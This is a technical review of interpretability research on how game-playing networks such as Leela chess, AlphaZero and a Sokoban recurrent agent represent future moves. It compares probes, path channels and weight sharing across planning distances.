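Cruz suggests that the low accuracy on the fourth move may mean Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly, or with more uncertainty, than the player's. The accuracy may also be low because the opponent can have several replies that lose equally fast, while the puzzle record lists only one. In Lichess puzzles, according to *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, only the first move has to be unique. The filter for the shorter puzzles requires an obvious reply at the second move but not at the fourth. For example, if the player threatens mate on h7 and the opponent can delay it only with one of two useless captures, the fifth move is predictable but the fourth could be either capture. Repeating the comparison on puzzles with a single best fourth move would show how much of the difference remains.

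It is more surprising that probes find the opponent's moves at all, since patching the square of the second or fourth move, when that move has a separate square, has no significant direct effect in any puzzle set. The two results are compatible because patching has an effect only if the square's vector differs between the original and altered boards and that difference changes the first move's score.

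The choice of altered boards could therefore hide information that the network uses. The alteration has to make the player's first move bad, and it can do this by spoiling the third move while leaving the opponent's reply unchanged. Patching the reply's square then replaces one record of the reply with another of the same move. A researcher could test this by comparing alterations that change the opponent's best reply with equally damaging ones that don't.

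The network may also have already used the information. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote unless a later layer removes it, so the network could use the reply to work out the third move in layer 8, and a probe could still read the reply in layer 13. Patching after layer 8 would then have little effect, though patching earlier might still have one. Or the network may store the same information on several squares, so replacing one copy would have little effect.

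Alternatively, the network may never use the reply. Information about which pieces can capture on a square has many uses, and a trained probe may combine it to predict the reply even if Leela never does. This is more plausible for the second move than for the fourth, because probing the random network also gave relatively good results for the second move.

Researchers can test at intermediate layers whether the network uses one predicted move to find another. They could delete the direction that a second-move probe reads, run the network for a few more layers, and check whether a third-move probe still works. If the third-move probe's accuracy falls much more than it does after deleting a random direction, the network probably uses the second move to find the third. If accuracy doesn't change, the network may also store the second move elsewhere, or it may not use it to find the third. Deleting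 the second move from several squares at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

Probes of the same kind can read the second move, which is the opponent's, as well as the third and fifth, but the network's choice depends on the squares of these moves to very different degrees. Similar probe accuracy on the third and fifth moves is therefore weak evidence that the network handles them in the same way.

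### What a separate probe for each move leaves open

Cruz trained a separate probe for each move, so their success at several distances fits a time-specific code as well as a time-general one.

Separate probes can be more informative when they fail than when they succeed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, stores its plan as a list of the actions it will take in one step, two steps and so on up to ten. The probes for these actions did better than probes that read only the visible puzzle, but not by much, and the study rejects the idea that the agent plans this way. Such a list should have been easy to read, so the poor results count against it.

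*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the work on Leela and Sokoban "task-specific and horizon-bound". It says something similar about probes for language models, where the researcher chooses in advance how many words or word fragments ahead the probe predicts.

No published study appears to have trained a probe on one future move in a board-game network and tested it on a different move. Cruz's preprint reports no such test, and the abstract of the journal version doesn't mention one.

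### A transfer test for Leela

The missing experiment would train separate probes on the third, fifth and seventh moves and test each one, without retraining, on all three. The choice of puzzles matters most. In set 1123456, the third move has the AAC pattern, while the fifth and seventh have ABC. If a third-move probe failed on the fifth move in this set, the cause could be the different pattern rather than how far ahead the move is.

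In some sets, the pattern is the same across distances. Set 12345 has ABC at both the third and fifth moves, and set 11223 has AAC at both. The corresponding seven-move sets are 1234567 and 1122334. Every puzzle in these sets has a label for each distance, so all the probes can train on the same boards. Training probes on set 12345 and testing them on set 11223 could help compare the effect of changing the pattern with the effect of changing the distance.

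The main obstacle is the small amount of data. A bilinear probe of the 2024 design has two 32 × 768 matrices, or about 49,000 weights, but the whole seven-move collection has only about 2,200 puzzles. Cruz searched 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, and the database has since grown to about 5.8 million, according to *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. The same filter might now yield about 3,200 seven-move puzzles, but these would still be divided among many patterns.

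Dropping the weak-network filter for the training puzzles would help more, because the probe needs lines that Leela expects, whether or not a weaker network also finds them. A researcher could play out Leela's preferred moves for both sides and use those as labels, which would also remove the mismatch with the recorded line. The hard puzzles could then be used only for testing. Puzzles from the same game can share most of the board, so they should all go into either training or testing, as in the work on visual diffusion models.

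It would also help to know that the later move in each test puzzle affects Leela's output. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present when patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they patched. Applying this rule separately to the fifth and seventh moves would exclude puzzles with no detectable effect, which would otherwise dilute the comparison.

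The probes should read the state after layer 11. Cruz's description doesn't specify which square the later probes start from, so they could take two forms. One starts from the first move's square and predicts the third, fifth or seventh move. The other starts from the player's previous move, so it predicts the third move from the first, the fifth from the third and the seventh from the fifth. If only the second form transferred, Leela would probably be linking successive moves in the same way without giving them all a common mark.

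The test also needs the usual controls: removing the player's other later squares from the candidates, repeating the whole matrix on a random network, and scoring decoy squares.

The table gives the predictions for the third and fifth moves. The last column is for a new probe that takes the two squares as input and predicts which move comes first.

| What Leela stores | Third-move probe tested on the fifth move | Third-move probe tested on the fourth move | Telling the third move from the fifth |
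|---|---|---|---|
| One code for all the player's later moves | As good as the fifth-move probe | Much worse than the fourth-move probe | About 50% |
| The same code, fainter with distance | As good as the fifth-move probe | Much worse than the fourth-move probe | Above 50% |
| A separate code for each distance | No better than on a random network | No better than on a random network | Well above 50% |
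| A shared code with a time marker | Worse than the fifth-move probe, but better than on a random network | Much worse than the fourth-move probe | Well above 50% |
| One flag for every important square | As good as the fifth-move probe | As good as the fourth-move probe | About 50% |

The fainter code matters because Cruz's accuracies fall with distance. In the invented two-number example from earlier, suppose the third move's mark is (2, 0) and the fifth's is (1, 0). A third-move probe then identifies the fifth move 76% of the time, as it did under the mixed code. But a fifth-move probe also scores 76% on the fifth move, compared with 92% under the mixed code. A low transfer score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a probe trained on the same target.

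The reverse transfer would be even more informative, because under the fainter code the fifth-move probe finds the third move 92% of the time, more often than it finds the fifth move it was trained on. Leela could also recover the order of the moves from the strength of the mark, without a separate direction for time. In the example, strength alone identifies the square of the earlier move 76% of the time.

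If the probes transferred, the next step would be to test whether Leela uses what they share. A researcher could delete the third-move probe's direction from the fifth move's square and compare the damage to the first move with the damage from deleting random directions. When Jenner's team tried this for the third move, the two kinds of deletion did similar damage.

### Concept vectors that must work at every depth

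AlphaZero is the self-taught chess program that Leela reimplements. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for directions that represent chess concepts, including ones that human players might not know. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with the rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters studied positions chosen with such concepts and afterwards found more of AlphaZero's moves, which may look like successful transfer.

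Schut and colleagues distinguish static concepts, which appear in a single position, from dynamic ones, which appear over a sequence. To find a dynamic concept, they compare a good line from AlphaZero's search with a worse one. They look for a vector *v* that scores the good line higher at every depth *t*:

*v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*(good) > *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*(worse)

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the network's internal state for the position reached after *t* moves. Among the vectors that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to give a vector with few non-zero entries.

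A single vector therefore covers all the depths because the method requires it to. Such a vector can exist even when the depths have nothing in common. For example, a vector halfway between two unrelated directions can detect both. In a layer with many more dimensions than comparisons, a suitable vector will almost always exist. A vector that also separated new lines of play would be better evidence of a real concept, but it could still combine a different direction for each depth.

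The network also has an easier task than in the Leela experiments, because it receives the later position as input at each depth. *z*<sub>5</sub> therefore describes a board the network has received, whereas Cruz's fifth-move probe has to find a move on a board that Leela hasn't received. This difference can affect accuracy. When a video diffusion model drew a whole chess line from the first position, its later move was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% when it received the later board and made a new prediction.

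A researcher could use Schut and colleagues' method to test for sharing by fitting the vector to positions at some depths, such as one and three moves into the lines, and checking whether it also separates positions five moves in. Success would show that AlphaZero's network represents a concept similarly at different depths in a line. To learn about future moves, the researcher would have to fit and test the vector on internal states from the first position alone.

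## Sokoban: one set of plan channels, with separate near and far parts

Researchers can read planned moves from single channels of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and they have measured how far ahead each kind of channel predicts. This is similar to testing whether a probe for one of Leela's future moves also works for another, which nobody has done.

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. There is no opponent, so every move in the line is the agent's own. The lines are also much longer than Cruz's seven moves, and researchers have tested predictions up to 50 moves ahead.

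### The DRC(3,3) network

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state from one move to the next and can continue a plan it began several moves earlier, whereas Leela starts afresh at each position. The numbers in DRC(3,3) mean that the network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation.

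Each layer's state has 32 channels, for a total of 96. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The layers update these grids by convolution: the new number on a square depends on the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. The weights are the same at every square and on all three passes. (A side route also spreads averages and maxima across the whole board.)

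This design forces the network to use the same weights for a plan to push a box to the right, wherever on the board the push will happen. Sharing across time is optional, because the network could use one channel for pushes it will make soon and another for later ones.

The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in simulator or example solutions. It received rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and a small penalty for every step. One research group trained a copy for 250 million steps, and it solved 97.3% of ordinary levels not used in training. Another group trained its own copy for two billion steps, and it solved 99.3%.

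### One probe for every distance

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, tests whether the first of these networks stores its plan as a map of directions. Each square gets two labels. The approach label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the push label is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never.

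The researchers get the labels from the rest of the game, so the labels change as the agent moves. Suppose the agent will push one box off a square to the right two steps from now, and another box down off the same square twenty steps from now. The square's push label is "right" until the first push and "down" after it.

The main probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It has 160 weights, one for each pairing of a number with one of the five answers, and it uses the same weights at every square. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared it with a probe that reads only what is visible on the square, and repeated the comparison with probes that read a 3 × 3 block of squares.

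Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be quite accurate by always giving that label. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it gives that label. The table shows the average F1 score across the five labels for probes applied to the network's middle layer.

| Label | Area the probe reads | F1 from the network's state | F1 from the visible board |
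|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Approach | 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Push | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Push | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Letting the network probes also read neighbouring squares improves them little, so the network's information about a square is mostly in its activations at that square. The comparison with probes of the visible board is less demanding than it looks, because a single square of the board rarely gives any hint of where a box will go. A copy of the network with random weights, the control used for Leela, would have been a stricter baseline.

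Neither label specifies when the move will happen. "Next" may mean in one step or in forty, so a single probe covers every distance by design. The same paper's probes for the action a fixed number of steps ahead performed poorly. This is consistent with a plan stored as a map of directions, which doesn't give the time of each move.

That doesn't show that the code is time-general, because a probe trained on all distances together can combine separate signals for near and far moves. Later work on the other network suggests that probes do combine several channels.

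An average over all distances could also hide failures on distant moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues checked this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), using the network trained for two billion steps. Their probe for box pushes, which reads all three layers, was over 90% accurate up to about 50 steps ahead.

The undated labels don't suit every game. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on a version of Pac-Man and found little evidence that it stored the agent's next approach to each square. Probes did better when the label covered only the next 16 steps. Bush and colleagues suspect the agent plans as far as its next goal, such as a pill, and that 16 steps only roughly matches that distance.

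### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these directions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

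In the last layer, the probe's vectors worked in 98.8% of the levels with two paths for the agent and 80.6% of those with two routes for a box. Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the earlier layers, the probe's vectors worked less often for boxes, at 56.2% and 72.7%, but still far more often than random ones. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the directions that probes found in Leela.

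The same "never" vector worked along whole routes, so the network probably responds to it in much the same way on nearer and farther squares. However, the routes had to fit on an 8 × 8 board, and the results aren't broken down by distance.

Another experiment changed a later move to see its effect on an earlier one. In each of 200 further levels, one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The agent failed all 200 levels without intervention. When the researchers added a vector for the agent's later step into the corridor, it often pushed the nearer box out of the way instead and solved the level. As in Leela's g6 puzzle, information about a later move determined the first one.

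Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the trained network and asked whether it plans, without giving them internet access. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings, and they did best on the probing results. The paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

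### Path channels

Researchers can also read the plan without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network trained for two billion steps. One channel, for example, is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box down. In this network, a planned route appears as a trail of active squares that continues in another channel where the route turns.

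The table lists the groups of channels. The last column shows how often the researchers could make the agent take a different move of their choosing by editing channels at 10,000 points in its games.

| Group | Channels | What they mark | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will move in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
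| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions | Not reported |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | The agent's next move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, some boxes or the agent | Not reported |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern | Not reported |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. To test whether these channels carry the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels' stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board and the other channels. This removes a channel's memory but still lets it function within the current step.

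Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in number, the researchers also erased a random set of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore stores its plan mainly in the path channels. The other 37 include the next-action channels, which largely determine the move, but the network recomputes these at each step, so little is lost when their memory is erased.

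By comparison, the 2024 probes scored 82.5% for box moves and 20.7% for agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence is clear for agent moves but slight for box moves, where the editing score of 86.3% and the probe score of 82.5% have overlapping margins of error. All these scores concern the agent's immediate move, so they provide little evidence about channels that hold moves for much later.

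### Near and far moves

Taufeeque and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the path channels predict moves at different distances. Short-term channels predict well up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict well from there to the end of the game. The eight next-action channels predict the next move almost perfectly but are useful only for that move.

A channel is one fixed direction in the network's state, so measuring it at every distance is close to a transfer test, which applies one unchanged probe at every distance. If the network had a single code that faded with distance, every channel would do best on near moves. But some channels do better on distant moves, so the network must store near and far moves at least partly in different ways.

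The researchers labelled the channels by hand and classed seven of the 20 box-movement channels as long-term, with at least one for each direction. They classed only one of the ten agent-movement channels as long-term. There may be fewer of these because the network can derive much of the agent's path from the boxes' routes. For example, the agent has to stand one square above a box to push it down, and one agent channel copies a box channel's pattern, shifted up by one square.

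The number of channels per direction is poor evidence of a time-specific code, because time isn't the only reason to have several. A convolution moves information one square at a time, so copies of a channel in successive layers let a plan spread several squares in a single step. Better evidence comes from how well each channel predicts at different distances and from what happens when two planned moves need the same square.

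### Two boxes on one square

Suppose the agent will push one box rightward across a square and later push another box down from the same square. Before the first push, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at that square. The short-term "down" channel becomes active only once the first box has moved.

A simplified formula for a channel's value on a square helps to explain the handover:

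*h* ≈ *o* · tanh(*μ* + *i* · *j*)

Here *i* is the new content, *j* is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it enters, *o* scales the result and *μ* is a constant. The formula is an approximation because it replaces the layer's older memory with its average. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this replacement lowers the network's performance by about 21%.

Before the push to the right, the short-term "right" channel holds the gate *j* of the short-term "down" channel near zero. The long-term "down" channel is already sending a signal, but the closed gate keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive. After the push, the network receives the new board, and its response to the moved pieces cancels the completed move. The short-term "right" channel then becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active.

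With invented values of *i* = *o* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0, raising *j* from 0.05 to 0.9 raises *h* from 0.04 to 0.60. The long-term signal can stay the same throughout, because the gate controls whether the short-term channel responds to it.

The gate is part of a wider competition. On each square, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and the strongest usually wins. This lets the network select one of two routes for the same box. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

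The separate long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can keep both the push to the right and the later push down. If it had only one channel per direction, the first push would tend to suppress the second as if it were a competing move, which is one form of interference that sharing can cause.

The push label in the 2025 probes records only the next push from each square, so it omits the second box here until the first has moved. A single probe can therefore predict that label accurately even when the network also represents a later move that the label omits.

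Two time ranges would not be enough for every puzzle. If the agent had to push three boxes across one square in three directions, two of the moves would have to be stored in long-term channels, and those channels alone wouldn't show which of the two comes first. The network might recover the order from the positions of the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't yet explain how or when the network switches from one box to another, so they can't fully explain what makes a move count as near or far.

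It is also unclear how much the network depends on the long-term channels, because the memory experiment erased them together with the short-term channels. A useful follow-up would erase only the long-term channels, in levels where two routes cross and in similar levels where they don't. If these channels mainly keep crossing routes apart, erasing them should reduce performance far more in the levels where routes cross.

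### How a path grows

A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies around each square. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels, which they call plan-extension kernels, that lengthen a planned path. If the "right" channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would land. A backward kernel activates it on the square to the left, where the box would have come from.

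Suppose a box is in column 3 and a target is in column 7 of the same row. Other weights, which respond to the visible objects, start the plan at both ends by activating the "right" channel in columns 3 and 6. The forward kernel then adds column 4, the backward kernel adds column 5, and the two parts meet. The kernels that handle turns, by passing activity to a channel for another direction, are weaker, so paths tend to continue straight where they can.

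The same weights extend a path near the box, near the target or anywhere between, and they also shorten it. When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values, which the kernels pass back along the path until the network drops that part of the route. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive, the neighbouring part of the path did not fade in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attributed the difference to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

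A more distant plan needs more passes through these weights. Bush and colleagues varied the corridor length in their blocked-corridor levels and made the agent stand still for a few steps before it could move. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed to wait three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long.

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, found a similar trade-off in new agents that run through their layers only once per move. According to the agent-movement probes, a four-layer agent began with a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. The two agents performed almost equally well.

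The time a path takes to grow can determine which route the agent chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The agent chose the longer route when both needed two more squares to reach the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two. The agent's usual preference for short routes therefore seems to arise largely because the network finishes them sooner.

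The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on a 40 × 40 board its planned path faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the state by 1.2 let it solve that level and raised the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. A factor of 1.4 could make the plan chaotic. Running the network on larger boards also required replacing its output stage, which fits only the original board size. The fact that one adjustment lengthens paths across the whole board is good evidence for a general extension mechanism, though its signal weakens with distance.

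The network reuses the same weights along a route, but it learned the extension pattern separately for short-term and long-term channels. A convolution has a separate kernel for each pair of channels, so the short-term and long-term "down" channels use different weights, even if training has given them the same pattern. The individual kernels also vary, and many are shifted or have an extra square or two compared with the ideal form.

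Distance along a route is also different from distance in time. The agent may wait until the end of the game to push a box that is only two squares from its target. The kernels extend paths through space, while the short-term and long-term channels separate moves by when they will happen.

### Four more training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks, each trained from a different random start. This time they labelled the channels automatically, requiring an AUROC above 0.95. A channel counted as long-term if it met this threshold for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead and predicted moves 50 steps ahead better than it predicted the next move.

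Each of the four networks had between 26 and 31 short-term channels. Three had five long-term channels, and the other had two. All four had similar plan-extension kernels, and most showed a clear pattern of suppression between directions.

The exact numbers depend on the labelling method. In the original network, this method found five long-term channels, while the hand-made list has nine. The evidence that the split exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many channels are on each side. The researchers don't report checking for the handover between crossing boxes or repeating the memory experiment in the new networks, so the evidence for how the two types of channel work together still comes from one network.

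### Which parts are time-general

| Part of the network | Near and far moves |
|---|---|
| Weights within one channel | The same at every square and on every pass |
| Plan-extension pattern | Similar, but with separate weights for near and far channels |
| Box-movement channels | Partly separate, with a boundary at about ten steps |
| Suppression between directions | Near moves only |
| Next-action channels | The next move only |

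The channels for box movement are partly shared across future time steps. Within each range, near or far, one channel covers many distances, so the network doesn't encode the twentieth and thirtieth steps separately. How much the two ranges share channels seems to depend on the direction of the push.

For down, left and right, the long-term channel fades as the short-term one becomes active, but for up it stays active. In an idealised version with one channel of each type, written as (short-term, long-term), a far upward push would be (0, 1) and a near one (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. This is a mixed code, in which near and far moves share some content and differ in the rest. A downward push would change from (0, 1) when far to (1, 0) when near, with a cosine of 0.

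Researchers could test this by training a probe on pushes due within ten steps and applying it, unchanged, to pushes more than 20 steps away. The probe should transfer better for upward pushes than for the other three directions. The 29 combined channels could weaken this difference, but nobody has reported how their predictions vary with distance.

Another Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues trained would be a natural next network to test. Like Leela, it has no memory between moves and uses different weights in each layer. The accuracy of their probes rose until about the tenth of its 24 blocks for planned pushes, and until about the sixteenth for the agent's own planned steps. It is not known whether this agent also separates near moves from far ones. If it does, the split can't depend on carrying a plan from one move to the next, and there would be more reason to look for a similar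 split in Leela.

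## What reuse saves and what it costs

The Sokoban network uses the same weights to extend a route from one end to the other, but it has partly separate channels for near and far moves. A single mechanism for all distances would leave the network with less to learn and store. This saving, which comes from having one part do several jobs, is called representational economy. But sharing also has disadvantages, which may make some duplication worthwhile.

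### Three kinds of saving

Suppose a chess network must recognise three tactical patterns, each of which may matter at the third, fifth or seventh move. It needs nine detectors if each works at a single distance, but only three if each works at any distance. With twenty patterns, it needs 60 single-distance detectors or 20 that work at any distance.

Reuse could save parameters, directions or the training data needed for each skill. In Leela, parameters are not very scarce. An attention head uses its query and key matrices to match squares, and two more matrices to copy information and write the result. Each matrix has 768 × 32 weights, so a head has about 98,000, not counting smolgen. If Leela had separate heads for the third, fifth and seventh moves instead of one shared head, the two extra heads would add less than 0.2% to its 109 million parameters.

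Directions are not very scarce either. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly and only a few are active at once. Only active features add noise through these overlaps, so nine detectors are hardly noisier than three if the same number are active at a time.

The saving in training data probably matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern decides the game at the third move in 1,000,000 training positions, at the fifth in 100,000 and at the seventh in 10,000. A detector for the seventh move alone would learn from 10,000 examples, while one shared across all three moves would learn from 1,110,000.

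Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, describe the same advantage in general terms and add that a reused part may handle a wider range of inputs. Their example is a network that has to compute both *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e*. If each variable is at most 10, *c* + *d* can reach 20, so a shared multiplier is trained on larger numbers than it would be if it computed only *a* × *b*.

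They also point out that if the parts are separate, training can change one without damaging another. This could matter in chess, where the opponent has three replies before the seventh move but only one before the third, so a combination that ends at the seventh move has more ways to fail. A shared detector strict enough for those combinations might miss good ones that end at the third move.

### Keeping the moves apart

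A shared code also has to preserve the order of the moves. With three patterns and three distances, a mixed code can do this using six directions (three for the patterns and three time markers) instead of nine.

The mixed code fails when two moves land on the same square. Suppose the player's rook captures on h4 at the third move, the opponent recaptures, and the player's queen captures there at the fifth. If the network simply adds up the marks, the vector on h4 gains

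*c*<sub>rook</sub> + *t*<sub>3</sub> + *c*<sub>queen</sub> + *t*<sub>5</sub>

If the queen captures first and the rook second, the sum is the same, even though the player loses a queen instead of a rook. A separate direction for each combination of piece and time would distinguish the two orders, but it would lose the benefit of reuse.

This problem may rarely arise in Leela, because it has a separate vector for each square and the player's later moves usually land on different squares. Exchanges on a single square are the main exception. In Sokoban, routes often cross, so the separate near and far channels are more useful.

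Separate directions also make it harder to reuse the parts that read them. Csordás and colleagues note that if a network stores two variables in different parts of one vector, a component that operates on them has to select which one to read. If Leela stored the third and fifth moves along unrelated directions, a head that read only one direction would miss the other move. A head can read several directions, but it has to learn each one.

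The planning model by Jensen and colleagues keeps future steps completely separate. Each unit in the model stands for being at one location after a given number of steps. An agent that plans six steps ahead on a 3 × 3 grid therefore needs nine units for the present and nine for each future step, or 63 in total. The number grows in proportion to the planning distance. When the activity settles, it has the form

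*r*<sub>δ,i</sub> ∝ exp(*βR*<sub>δ,i</sub>) · (Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *r*<sub>δ−1,j</sub>) · (Σ<sub>k</sub> *A*<sub>ki</sub> *r*<sub>δ+1,k</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>δ,i</sub> is the activity of the unit for location *i* after δ steps, *R*<sub>δ,i</sub> is the reward there at that time, and *β* sets how much reward counts. *A*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the agent can step from *j* to *i*, and 0 otherwise. A location is most active if it offers a reward at the right time and the agent can both reach it from a location active one step earlier and move from it to a location active one step later.

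The same map, *A*, links every pair of consecutive steps, but each link has its own connections, so a network has to learn the map several times. Jensen and colleagues call this inefficient. They suggest that the brain may replay remembered routes to teach all the copies from the same experience, which would save training data, as shared connections would, while keeping the copies separate.

In return, the model can handle places whose value changes with time. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four. A plan that averaged over time would mark both places as good without showing when to be at each.

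The recurrent networks reliably learned a separate representation for each future step only in the hardest of three tasks, where the reward at each location changed with every step. Networks trained on a fixed or moving goal found solutions that needed fewer resources but failed on the hardest task. Networks trained on the hardest task could also do the easier ones, so the separate representations were more general here.

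Timing matters in chess too. In the g6 puzzle, the rook gives mate on h4 only after Black's capture opens the h-file. If Leela represented h4 as a good square for the rook but didn't represent when to move there, it might move the rook too early.

### Using a mechanism twice in a row

The number of layers also limits reuse. Csordás and colleagues explain that a transformer can use a single multiplier for *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, because one layer can compute both products at once. For *a* × *b* × *c*, it needs the first product before it can compute the second, so the second multiplication has to happen in a later layer. Unless the network repeats its layers, that later layer has its own weights and needs its own multiplier.

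L12H12's direct routes from the third and fifth moves to the first are like the two separate products, so one head in one layer is enough. Working back one move at a time is like the triple product and would require similar mechanisms in at least two of Leela's layers.

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, avoid this duplication. Researchers often test them on questions that combine two facts. For example, a network trained on the facts that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth works at a museum may be asked where Anna's mother works. It has to retrieve the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. In an ordinary transformer, the later layers can't use a fact stored only in the early layers.

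*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a test with 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact individually, but 5% of them never appeared in combination with others. Nearly 2,000 test questions each combined two of these facts. Ordinary transformers struggle with such questions, but a network that ran the same four layers repeatedly learned to answer them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which looping gives the higher layers access to what the lower layers have learned about single facts.

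In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer learned to combine facts in two passes, but its accuracy stayed far from perfect, especially on unfamiliar combinations. Although shared weights let the network store each fact once, the second pass still has to read the intermediate answer in the form the first pass left it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports a related problem when networks repeat their layers far more often than in training. The intermediate information gradually becomes less usable, and small errors build up because the network does little to correct them.

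Leela doesn't repeat its layers, and a commenter on the online post by Jenner and colleagues suggested that this may make deeper look-ahead hard to learn. The commenter noted that another chess transformer seemed to stop improving at about eight layers, but this is weak evidence because many other things could explain it.

The similar bishop-control features in layers 1, 7 and 8 of BT4, the newer Leela network, could be copies of this kind. Lin and colleagues checked many of their features against simple chess rules, including two that respond to squares the player's bishop can reach. The bishop could reach the square in 86.3% of the sampled cases where the layer 7 feature was active, and in 98.7% of those where the layer 8 feature was active.

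The copies don't show that BT4 applies the mechanism repeatedly. Knowing which squares a bishop controls is useful at many stages of the computation, and training may have produced redundant copies. If BT4 did use the copies in sequence, the feature in layer 8 should sometimes depend on the result from layer 7. For example, it might respond to a square that the bishop could reach only in two moves. Lin and colleagues don't report such a test.

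### Whether training finds the saving

Even when reuse would save effort, training may not produce it. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training a network, freezing its weights and learning a mask that keeps or removes each weight for a chosen task. A penalty on each kept weight makes the mask remove those the task doesn't need, and the remaining weights are the part of the network that does the task.

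In one experiment, networks received four numbers and had to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs but were otherwise identical tasks, so a network could have used one adder for both. The table shows the accuracy of a feed-forward network and of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, after masking.

| Weights kept | Feed-forward, *a* + *b* | Feed-forward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
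|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those needed for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The networks could still calculate *c* + *d* after losing the weights they needed for *a* + *b*, so they had learned addition separately for each sum.

Networks seem to share fewer weights between tasks when they have spare capacity. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels rearranged in a series of different ways. A new first layer could have undone each rearrangement and left the rest of the network unchanged. But the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while the network had spare capacity, and shared more only when it began to run out. Leela may also have enough spare parameters that it has little need to share them.

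When networks did share weights, it was usually because the tasks used the same inputs and outputs. A network that used the same input and output units to add or multiply two numbers shared many weights between the two operations in its first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the tasks are.

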